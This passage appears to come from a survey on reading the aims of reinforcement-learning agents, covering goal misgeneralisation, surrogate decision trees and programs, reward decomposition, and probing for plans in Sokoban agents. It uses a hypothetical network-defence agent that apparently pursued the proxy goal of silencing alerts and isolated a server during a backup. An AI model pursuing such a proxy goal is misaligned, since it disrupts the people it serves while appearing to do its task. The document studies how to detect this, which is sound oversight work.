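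Suppose the company rewarded its agent for removing intruders and, unlike in the earlier examples, the training simulator never ran a backup large enough to set off alerts. During training, alerts then appeared only when there was an intruder, and isolating the affected server both removed the intruder and lowered the alert count.

| Situation | Occurred in training? | Does isolating remove an intruder? | Does isolating lower the alert count? |
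|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder who sets off alerts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No intruder and no alerts | Yes | No | No |
| Noisy backup with no intruder | No | No | Yes |
| Intruder who sets off no alerts | No | Yes | No |

An agent that aimed to remove intruders and one that aimed to lower the alert count would have acted the same way throughout training, with the same return and logs, so no one could tell from the training record, however long, which aim the agent had. The noisy backup was the first situation in which the two aims required different actions, and the agent took the action that lowered the alert count.

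This is evidence that the agent aimed to lower the alert count, but it isn't conclusive. An agent that aimed to remove intruders would also have isolated the server if it had mistaken the backup for a theft, and nothing in its training would have taught it to tell the two apart.

The reviewer could learn more by running a copy of the agent in a simulator, without searching its network for a goal. One test is to simulate an intruder who sets off no alerts but shows up in the agent's other readings, perhaps through an unfamiliar login. If the agent isolates the server, it is not just responding to alerts. If it waits, it may be indifferent to quiet intruders or may have failed to recognise this one. If the agent can switch off alert rules, a better test is to simulate an obvious attack. An agent that switched off the alert rule and left the intruder alone would be hard to describe as aiming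 to remove intruders.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

An agent shows goal misgeneralisation when it remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

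The agent could have learned to go right or to go to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic, however, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and its values hardly changed when a coin was visible. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different goals, neither of which was the coin. Someone who inferred the agent's aim from its value function would have predicted the wrong behaviour at the wall.

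"Go right" is still an incomplete description of the agent's aim, because the coin had some influence on its behaviour. The agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

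Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to decide whether it makes sense to say an agent has a goal, which was the difficulty with the thermostat. They compare how well two kinds of explanation predict the agent's path, one in which it pursues one of many possible goals and one in which it follows a fixed rule without a goal. In a small grid world, the probability that the agent was pursuing a goal was 0.9999 for one that went to where its goal used to be, but only 0.07 for one that got stuck when it started from a new position. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and it requires a prior judgement of how likely each goal is.

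Goal misgeneralisation differs from a badly designed reward in that the unwanted behaviour scores poorly rather than well. The company can therefore apply its training reward to the agent's actions on the night of the outage. If isolating the server earned points, the reward function needs correcting. If it lost points, the agent may have learned a different aim, or had the right aim but too little information.

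More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah and colleagues, 2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with an algorithm called ACE learned to pursue the coin without such variety in its original training. The agent kept learning in the new levels, where it received no information about rewards.

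*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few varied examples may not be enough. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1 and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. If the situations that distinguish the two goals make up no more than a share ε of training, an agent can pursue the wrong goal in all of them and still meet that standard. With ε = 0.01, training could include a noisy backup on one night in 200 and still leave the defence agent aiming to lower the alert count.

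Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training the agent in situations where it has the most regret, meaning its return falls furthest short of the best possible. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret where that goal conflicts with the intended one, so training concentrates on those situations. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralisation. In simulated mazes, existing versions were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. The method needs a reward that is correct in the rare situations and a simulator that can create them, so it could not have helped the company if nobody had built backups into the simulator.

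### Narrowing the candidates

Amin and Singh are more optimistic about recovering an aim from behaviour if the observer can choose the environments. They set aside constant rewards and changes of scale, and show how experiments can remove the remaining ambiguity when rewards depend only on the state. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square *x*. It might value only *x*, or also a square *y* on the way. Adding walls that make the agent choose between the two can show whether it values *y*. If the agent chooses *y* when *y* is 4 steps away and *x* is 11, the observer also learns something about how much it values each square.

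An observer who can set up any environment needs few experiments. In each of the first experiments, the agent chooses between many pairs of states, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. With 1,000 states, this takes about 10 experiments to find the best state, 10 to find the worst, and 10 to measure all the others to within about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

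Observers infer an agent's reward much less accurately when they can't vary its environment. In Amin and Singh's simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards of up to 10, the best method using a single maze had an error of more than 5 on its worst square. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not be enough to determine which reward is right for another.

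However, Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally in every environment, including new ones. Unlike a human driver on unfamiliar terrain, who can make a new plan, a trained policy only applies the rule it has learned. Its actions in an unfamiliar network may therefore reflect incompetence rather than its aim. An observer who doesn't know how competent the agent is faces Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again.

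The company might not need to identify a unique aim if it only wants to predict what the agent will do. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that the inferred reward need not be the agent's true one when the purpose is to imitate the agent. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that data from sufficiently varied environments guarantees that an inferred reward will carry over to new ones, even if the reward remains partly ambiguous. For the defence agent, both aims lead to the same prediction about an ordinary attack but different predictions about the next noisy backup, which is the case the company most needs to predict.

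Such cases may also be predictable from how engineers trained the agent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them again with another object. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. They gave each object a score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores predicted the agent's choice. In about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

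The training had not required the agents' preferences to be so consistent. Shape usually influenced their choices more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. If the defence agent's preferences persisted in the same way, retraining it to ignore backups might not remove an earlier tendency to quieten alerts. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals, but they have tested it only in these mazes.

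### Attributing intentions from a log

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, attribute intentions to an agent from a log of its behaviour, without access to its network or reward function. They first describe each state with a few readable statements, such as "the agent is holding soup". They then count how often each action and next state follow, which gives a graph of states connected by probabilities. Next, an observer proposes desires for the agent. Each desire *d* is an action *a*_d to take in certain states, such as delivering soup when the agent is holding some at the counter. The strength of the intention in a state *s* is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire:

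$$I_d(s) = \sum_{\omega} P(\omega)\, P(a_d \mid \text{last state of } \omega)$$

Here ω runs over the paths from *s* to a state in which the agent could fulfil the desire. Suppose that after a first alert, the defence agent identifies a suspect server 70% of the time and then isolates it 90% of the time. If no other path leads to isolation, its intention to isolate a suspect server has a strength of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The observer also sets a commitment threshold, below which the method attributes no intention. After the first alert, the method would therefore attribute this intention to the agent at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. With a lower threshold, the method explains more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the explanations turn out to be wrong.

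Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on agents that play Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In one state, an agent's intention to deliver soup had a strength of 0.82. According to the method's explanation, the agent's next action had a 0.99 probability of furthering this intention, with an expected increase of only 0.01. In another kitchen, an agent never reached a state where it could fulfil any of the proposed desires, so the method could not explain its behaviour.

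They warn that people readily attribute human motives to agents, which risks self-deception and harm, and that impressions from a few interactions are only anecdotes. They therefore treat each desire they attribute to an agent as a hypothesis and test it on many observations. They still think attributing intentions is useful enough in practice to be justified, even if it may not be strictly correct.

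Even many observations would not separate the defence agent's two possible aims if they all came from training. "Isolate a server that has an intruder" and "isolate a server that is setting off alerts" would describe the same action in the same states, so both intentions would have the same strength. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge that one can't use their graphs to answer counterfactual questions, especially about actions that the agent rarely or never took in a given state. The company could not have used a graph built from a training log without noisy backups to predict what the agent would do during such a backup.

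## Readable models that imitate or replace the policy

A policy graph built from a log is one kind of surrogate model. The agent still chooses the actions, so an error in the graph misleads the reviewer but doesn't affect the network. Engineers can also have a readable model choose the actions. The reviewer can then read the policy in use, but any fault in the model is also a fault in the company's defences.

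Saulières's survey counts 34 works that build surrogates for policies and 54 that learn a readable policy directly. The same model can serve either purpose. The survey classes the tree-building and program-writing methods described below as surrogates because they imitate a neural network, but their designers meant the resulting trees and programs to replace the network.

### From a network to a decision tree

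A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. A tree for the defence agent might test whether a transfer exceeds 50 gigabytes, then whether it is after 10 p.m., and isolate the server if both are true. The obvious way to build one is to record a trained network's actions and fit a tree to the records. But one mistake by the tree can lead to situations the network never reached, which the records don't cover.

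Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deal with this by also collecting examples from the situations that the tree gets itself into. Their method, VIPER, works as follows:

1. Run the network for several episodes and record each state with the network's action.
2. Give each recorded state a weight that reflects how much a mistake there could cost.
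3. Draw a training set from the records in proportion to the weights, and fit a tree to it.
4. Run the tree, label each state it reaches with the action the network would have taken, and add these to the records.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the best tree from all the rounds.

The weight of a state compares what the network expects to earn there with what it would expect after the worst available action:

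$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this score is the same one HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose which moments to show people. For policy networks without Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead.

They justify the weights with an example in which the policy that agrees more often with the best one earns far less. With one choice of numbers, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor that runs 99 steps each way. The best policy goes left for 98 steps and then turns down a side passage to a prize of 300. A policy that always goes left agrees with the best policy in 99 of the 100 states it passes through, but misses the side passage and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right agrees in only one state out of 100, but reaches a prize of just under 300 at the far right end.

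In Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that won every point, as the original network did. An older method that doesn't use the weights needed 7,967 nodes to do as well. The tree for balancing a pole on a cart needed only 3 nodes, but the one for a simulated running robot needed 9,757 and still scored lower than the network (4,014 to 4,189). A tree that large is impossible to understand as a whole. A single decision is easier to follow. The Pong trees were at most 16 levels deep, so a reviewer would have at most 16 tests to check. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

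Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. For a simplified Pong, they extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. A verification program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. They added one test at the top of the tree, ran the verifier again, and proved that the tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

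The original network did not fail from that position. Engineers using the tree in place of the network could find and repair the fault, but a reviewer using the tree to explain the network would have blamed the network for a mistake it didn't make. Bastani and colleagues add that they can't tell whether the network has other failures of its own.

### How a good average hides the rare cases

Suppose the company keeps using its network to choose actions and uses a decision tree to explain the network. The engineers compare the two on 100,000 simulated steps, 100 of which involve a large transfer at night.

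| | Agreement on 99,900 ordinary steps | Agreement on 100 large night transfers | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 98% | 30% | 97.9% |
| Tree B | 98% | 100% | 98.0% |

Tree A is wrong in most of the situations that could lead to an incident like the outage, but its overall score is almost the same as Tree B's because those situations make up only 0.1% of the steps.

VIPER's weights are meant to favor important states, but here they would make the night transfers even rarer in the training set. Like the HIGHLIGHTS scores, the weights would be 12 for the decision at 2:14 and 33 for a quiet minute. If all the ordinary steps were like the quiet minute, the night transfers' share of the training set would fall from 0.1% to about 0.04%. That is sensible if the aim is a tree that earns a high return, but a reviewer who wants to understand the night transfers would do better to give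 them extra weight by hand.

The reviewer should also measure agreement on those transfers separately, using a simulator to produce enough of them. Thirty would be a modest start. Even if the tree and the network agreed on all 30, they could still disagree on nearly 10% of such transfers, because a tree with that disagreement rate would match the network on all 30 about one time in 20.

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *xSRL*, measured how attacks on an agent affect the fidelity of its explanation. They used a graph, much like the policy graphs described earlier, to summarise the behaviour of an agent that steers around obstacles to a goal. The graph correctly predicted 63.4% of the agent's actions in normal runs and 42.8% when an attacker interfered with them at a 50% attack rate. Some of that drop is unavoidable because interference makes behaviour less regular, but a security team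 most needs explanations during an attack.

They also asked 270 people what various agents would do in risky states, why, and whether they would succeed. For an agent with one kind of safety patch, people who saw the full explanation answered 81.1% of the questions correctly, even though the graph predicted only about 34% of that agent's actions. Correct answers to such questions are therefore weak evidence that an explanation matches an agent's individual actions.

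### Policies written as programs

A program can express rules that would be clumsy as a tree, such as one that depends on how fast a reading has changed. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) search for a policy among short programs. Engineers first write a sketch, a grammar that specifies what the programs may look like. For a car-racing simulator, the sketch allowed programs that switch between simple, standard controllers. Each controller responds to the current gap between a sensor reading and a target, the sum of recent gaps and the latest change in the reading. The search had to find how strongly the controllers should respond and when to switch between them.

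Searching directly for the program with the highest reward works badly, because a small change to a program can change its reward enormously. Verma and colleagues therefore train a neural network first and search for a program that imitates it. The method starts from the best of several rough imitations. It then drives a lap with the current program, records what the network would have done at each point, and searches similar programs for the one whose actions are closest to the network's. It repeats these steps until the reward no longer improves.

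One of the resulting programs controls acceleration using only 2 of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is almost exactly on the centre line, the program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 on the simulator's scale. Otherwise, it aims for 0.40. An engineer can see at once that the program ignores the other 27 sensors. If the defence agent had been a program like this, its engineers could have seen before the outage that it did not use the backup schedule.

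Even a program this short would not show whether the agent was aiming to remove intruders or to silence alerts. It also would not show why its numbers have the values they do. If it isolates servers above 50 gigabytes, only the training can explain why the limit is 50 and not 500.

The method depends on the sketch, which takes expertise to write. Without the sketch, the search found no program within its 12-hour limit that could complete a lap. Without the neural network to imitate, it found a slow program for the easier of two tracks and none for the harder one.

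### A separate Q-value for each kind of reward

Another way to build in an explanation is to keep the neural network but make it report more than one number per action. In reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2019, designers split the reward into types, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type *c*. It chooses the action with the highest total:

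$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Suppose the defence agent can either isolate the database server or monitor it by collecting extra logs while the transfer continues. Its reward has three parts: penalties for stolen data and downtime, and a small penalty for staff time.

| Type of reward | Isolate | Monitor | Advantage of isolating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen data | 0 | −45 | +45 |
| Downtime | −33 | 0 | −33 |
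| Staff time | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | −35 | −46 | +11 |

The last column shows, in the designers' own terms, that the agent chose to isolate rather than monitor because it expected a larger penalty from theft than from the outage. These values determine the action, whereas engineers could delete a belief map without affecting the agent's choice. If the penalty for stolen data were −30 instead of −45, the agent would monitor.

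The parts add up correctly only if they are all based on the same future behaviour. During training, each Q-value must therefore be updated using the next action with the highest total, even if another action would be better for that type of reward. Otherwise the value for stolen data could be based on the agent isolating the server next and the value for downtime on it not doing so, and their sum would combine two futures that can't both happen.

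Like any single Q-value, the −45 for stolen data doesn't show whether the agent expected an unlikely large theft or a certain small one. The label "stolen data" can also mislead, because it names the reward the agent learned the value from, not what produces the value in the current situation. If every alert in training came from a thief, a noisy backup that triggers an alert could lower the value for stolen data as much as a real theft would.

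Shefin and colleagues argue that reward decomposition was not built to explain safety, which designers often handle separately from the task. They train two extra value functions for an already trained agent, one for success at the task and one for the risk of breaking a safety constraint. These functions describe the agent without changing its behavior, but the risk estimate can also be used as a shield, which replaces any action whose risk exceeds a threshold with one from a safer policy. With the shield, the risk estimate can change the agent's actions as well as explain them.

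### Two designs for network defence

*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, which applied SHAP to network defenders, also replaced part of a defender with a readable rule. The defender protects a simulated factory network against either of two scripted attackers. One knows the network's layout and heads straight for the most important server, while the other explores. A controller decides which attacker is present and hands control to a neural network trained against it. The choice matters because one network lost an average of 13 points per episode against the direct attacker but 270 against the exploring one.

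Earlier work had used a learned neural controller to tell the two attackers apart. The researchers instead drew diagrams of each attacker's first moves and found that only the explorer scans two different hosts within the first four steps. Over 1,000 episodes, a rule based on this difference identified both attackers every time, as did a simple learned lookup table. Over the same four steps, the neural controller identified the direct attacker 76.8% of the time and never identified the explorer.

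| Defender, over 100 steps | Average score against the direct attacker | Average score against the explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Neural controller, earlier specialist networks | −18.49 | −47.60 |
| Neural controller, new specialist networks | −13.14 | −21.21 |
| One-rule controller, new specialist networks | −13.06 | −17.32 |

Most of the improvement came from better specialist networks, but the readable rule also contributed. The rule works so well partly because there are only two attackers, both of which follow fixed scripts. It would treat any third kind of attacker as one of these two. A reviewer could see from the rule why a particular specialist was in charge, but the rule does not explain the actions of that specialist, which is a neural network.

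*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Goel and Ahmad, 2026) restricts what a defending agent may do at each stage of an investigation. The system, C-MADF, uses past records to learn a causal graph of which network events lead to which others. It combines this graph with a list of investigation stages written by experts to produce a map of permitted steps, and sets the probability of any forbidden action to zero. For example, the agent can't go directly from a first alert to containing a threat, because the map requires evidence in between.

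Two neural networks then choose among the permitted actions. Training rewards one mainly for stopping threats and the other mainly for opposing unjustified disruption. If they disagree too much, or if the explanation's quality score is too low, the system passes the decision to a person. A reviewer could check which stages came before an isolation and whether the two networks agreed, but the final choice comes from networks that nobody can read.

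Zhang and colleagues tested C-MADF on a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, labeling each record as an attack or harmless. C-MADF wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless records, compared with 8.4%, 9.7% and 11.2% for three other detectors. It caught 96.1% of the attacks, compared with 94.1% for the best of the others. Without its causal model, it wrongly flagged 59.4% of the harmless records.

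Removing either network also raised the false-positive rate, to 21.2% without the cautious one and 25.1% without the threat-stopping one. The second result is odd because the system should have flagged less with only the cautious network left, yet it flagged more harmless records and caught slightly more attacks (97.2%). This conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' claim that the threat-stopping network helps to maintain sensitivity, so the two networks may not play the roles their rewards were meant to give them.

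Despite its low false-positive rate, the system could also produce mostly false alarms in a real network, where attacks may be much rarer than in the test data. Judging from the published figures, about six in seven test records were attacks. If only one in 1,000 were, the same rates would produce about 19 false alarms for every attack caught. Labelling records also doesn't test the main idea, that restricting the order of actions prevents needless disruption. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results from one laboratory dataset don't show that the system is ready for use.

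They also prove a limited guarantee about the map. If each step has at most a probability ρ of following a link that is not truly causal, the expected number of such steps in *T* steps is at most ρ*T*. With ρ at 2%, a 40-step investigation could include 0.8 such steps on average. The theorem doesn't establish how large ρ is, which depends on the quality of the records.

### Whether to replace the network

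The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. If an explanation matched an opaque model everywhere, the model would be unnecessary. A separate, simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its users may not know where. Tree A above is wrong in this way. There is little reason to accept an opaque model if an interpretable one does as well, and Rudin disputed the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate, particularly for data made up of meaningful, named quantities.

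Rudin was mainly concerned with models that make single predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. In tasks with many steps, small errors can build up, and the evidence that readable models can match networks is mixed. VIPER's trees matched the networks in Pong and pole-balancing, but the Pong tree received seven numbers extracted beforehand, such as the ball's position and speed, whereas the network worked from images. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree extracted from a network performs poorly when it can't approximate the network well, and recommends training the tree for the task itself.

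In the racing simulator, Verma and colleagues' readable programs took 13% longer than the neural network to complete a lap of one track and 45% longer on the other. However, they steered more smoothly and coped far better with faulty sensors. They also finished all four tracks they had not trained on, while the neural networks crashed on every one. On this evidence, a company might accept a slower readable policy because it is safer in unfamiliar conditions.

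In *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025) suspected that the programs finished the new tracks because they drove slowly, so they trained neural networks with the reward for forward speed halved. Of 30 networks trained on the easier track, 13 learned to complete it. Of those 13, 76% finished one new track and 69% finished the other. Of 15 networks trained on the harder track, four learned to complete it. All four also finished both new tracks used to test them, and they lapped the training track faster than the program did.

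Limiting the inputs had a similar effect in a set of grid-world tasks. Neural networks were trained on small grids with the same kind of sparse information as the programs, along with their own previous action. They then scored perfectly on much larger grids in four of five tasks, while the programs did so in two. Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to have an advantage in tasks that need structured memory, and want benchmarks that test this. But their results suggest that much of the programs' earlier success came from caution and few inputs, which engineers can also give a neural network.

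This weakens one argument for readable policies but doesn't show that they perform worse. The defence agent's inputs are named readings, the kind of data for which Rudin's case is strongest. The company could measure any loss in performance by running a decision tree and the network on the same simulated nights. If the network performed better overall, the company could still use a readable rule for the few actions that can take down a critical server, and leave the rest to the network. A rule that came from the same training might well have isolated the database server too, but an engineer could have tested it against a list of the company's scheduled jobs before it went into service.

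## What can be read from inside the network

When the company leaves a decision to a neural network, a reviewer with a copy of the network can look at the numbers it computes between the observation and the action, called activations. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before it. Activations are easy to record, but a list of several thousand numbers doesn't show which ones stand for an intruder, a backup or a plan to isolate a server.

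### Probing and intervention

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a network's activations. To look for "an intruder is present" in the defence agent, engineers would run the agent through many simulated nights, save its activations every minute, and label each minute from the simulator's records. They would then train the probe on some nights and test it on others. Most probes are linear. For each possible answer *k*, the probe has a list of weights *w*ₖ, which it multiplies by the activations *g* to get a score:

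$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

The probe's answer is the one with the highest score. Researchers keep probes simple so that a probe can't compute the answer itself. As a further check, they train the same kind of probe on the raw observation or on a network with random parameters. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes such a check on a network that predicts moves in a board game. Probes could recover the board from the trained network's activations but not from those of a random network.

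An accurate probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the agent uses it. Suppose one activation in the defence agent encodes the transfer volume and another encodes the hour, but the score for isolating a server depends only on the volume. A probe could distinguish night from day perfectly, even though the hour has no effect on what the agent does.

An intervention tests for use. Researchers change the activations, let the network finish its computation, and see whether the behaviour changes to match. One simple method adds the probe's own weights for the desired answer:

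$$g' = g + w_k$$

If adding the probe's weights for "night" changes only the activation for the hour, the agent acts as before, and the test correctly shows that it ignores the hour. But if large transfers in the probe's training data always happened at night, the probe might also give some weight to the volume. Adding its weights would then raise the volume activation, the agent would isolate the server, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the agent uses the hour.

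*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that changing an action alters the history on which later decisions depend, so researchers need to let the episode continue after an intervention, as in a counterfactual replay.

### An early case: the maze network

Researchers found a goal inside a trained network before they found a plan. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to show goal misgeneralisation. In training, a piece of cheese was always near the top right corner of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner.

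About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, that correspond roughly to the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high values marked the position of the cheese. Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze.

In another test on 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues replaced the values in the 11 channels with values from a different maze. The agent's most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place, so the channels also carried other information. Moving the real cheese steered the agent better than any of the edits, which suggests that the network also tracked the cheese in ways nobody had found.

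### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The agent is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), an actor-critic design without a planning module or an explicit model of the game. Each of its network's three memory layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network runs through its layers three times before each move. After 250 million training steps, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen.

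Earlier researchers had noticed that DRC agents solve more levels when made to stand still for the first few steps, as if they were using the time to plan. But complicated rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues therefore set three conditions for planning: the agent forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result.

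The researchers guessed that the agent would store a plan square by square, and probed for two concepts at each square: the direction in which the agent will move when it next steps onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either concept can also have the value "never". The researchers could label the data only after each episode had ended, because both concepts describe what the agent went on to do.

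The right answer about boxes is "never" for about nine squares in ten, so a probe that always gave that answer would be right about 90% of the time. Bush and colleagues therefore used the macro F1 score instead of plain accuracy. For each of the five answers, it combines the share of the probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases that the probe finds, then averages the five results. A perfect score is 1.

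| What the probe sees | Score for the agent's steps | Score for box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| One square of the board | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| A 3-by-3 patch of the board | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Activations for one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Activations for a 3-by-3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |

The ranges cover the three layers. The activations for a single square predict its future much better than the contents of that square and its neighbours on the board do. The probe for one square has only 160 parameters, so it is very unlikely to be computing the plan itself.

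When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, which resembles a method called bidirectional search. In one level, the agent's first plan would have pushed a box into a corridor that the agent itself needed to use. After a few more passes through the network, a longer route replaced it. The agent found another route when the researchers blocked its planned one with a new wall, but it sometimes kept to its old route when they removed a wall to open a shorter one.

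The effect of extra thinking time fits this account. When the agent stood still for five steps, its network made 15 more passes through its layers, and the plan that the probes read predicted the agent's later actions better. Bush and colleagues also built levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels without extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long, as one would expect if a path had to grow backward from the far end. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the stage when probes could first read its plans well.

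### Changing the plan

None of this shows that the plan causes the agent's moves. Bush and colleagues tested that on 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and on 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short option. The researchers added the weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and added the weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

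| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights did surprisingly well in some cases, and their success varied widely between sets. The box result is therefore modest evidence in layer 1 but strong evidence in layer 3. The agent could not solve another 200 levels without extra thinking time, but adding the right step to its plan could have the same effect as the extra time.

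Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar agent on difficult standard levels instead of specially built ones. Where *p* is a probe's weights and *h* the activations, they made the smallest change that raises the probe's score to a chosen level α:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Their results show that a network can contain information that has little effect on the agent's actions. The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86%, and interventions with it changed the agent's action as intended 49% of the time. A probe for which box the agent would move next scored 74%, but interventions with it worked only 5.5% of the time.

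The probe for the agent's own direction also had little effect, at 7%. Bush and colleagues had succeeded more than 90% of the time with a similar concept, but in a different test. They used levels with two workable routes and suppressed the whole of one, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues changed the activations for a single square and left the old plan in place everywhere else.

They also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though it loses points by doing so. The circles give it more time to compute. Its plan improved faster during them than at other times, and about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared when the researchers gave it six steps to think before moving. Someone who looked only at how these moves affect the puzzle could not explain them.

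### How the network builds the plan

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was still weak, because it came mostly from watching examples. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went beyond examples by examining the network's weights, which are the same in every level. They also inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory and found that they could read the plan directly, without probes. In a "right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right.

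They labeled 59 of these channels "path channels". When they erased the values those channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels that the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels caused a drop of 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

Some of the network's connections extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. When two paths for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this, both paths stayed active. This is much better evidence of evaluation than a plan that appears to change on screen.

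The network also doesn't choose routes the way its reward would suggest. Its path channels don't reflect length at all, even though the agent lost 0.1 points for each step in training, which should give longer routes a lower value. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that path is the first to connect a box to a target, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two. Saying that the agent chose a route because it was shorter would predict its behaviour well but misdescribe how it chose.

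### What a plan would give a reviewer

Training does not guarantee that an agent has a rationale for its actions, but the network may still contain one. The Sokoban agents learned only from reward and were not explicitly trained to plan, yet they formed plans in their path channels. Unlike a belief map, these plans help determine what the agents do.

A plan like this is still not a recorded rationale, because the network overwrites it as the episode goes on. To recover it, the reviewer would have to recompute the activations at 2:14 from the exact network that was running that night and every observation it had received since the episode began.

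The reviewer might then probe for "data will leave the network in the next ten minutes". If the probe gave a high score at 2:14, and lowering that score made the agent wait, this would be good evidence that the agent isolated the server because it expected a theft, which a log of its actions could not show.

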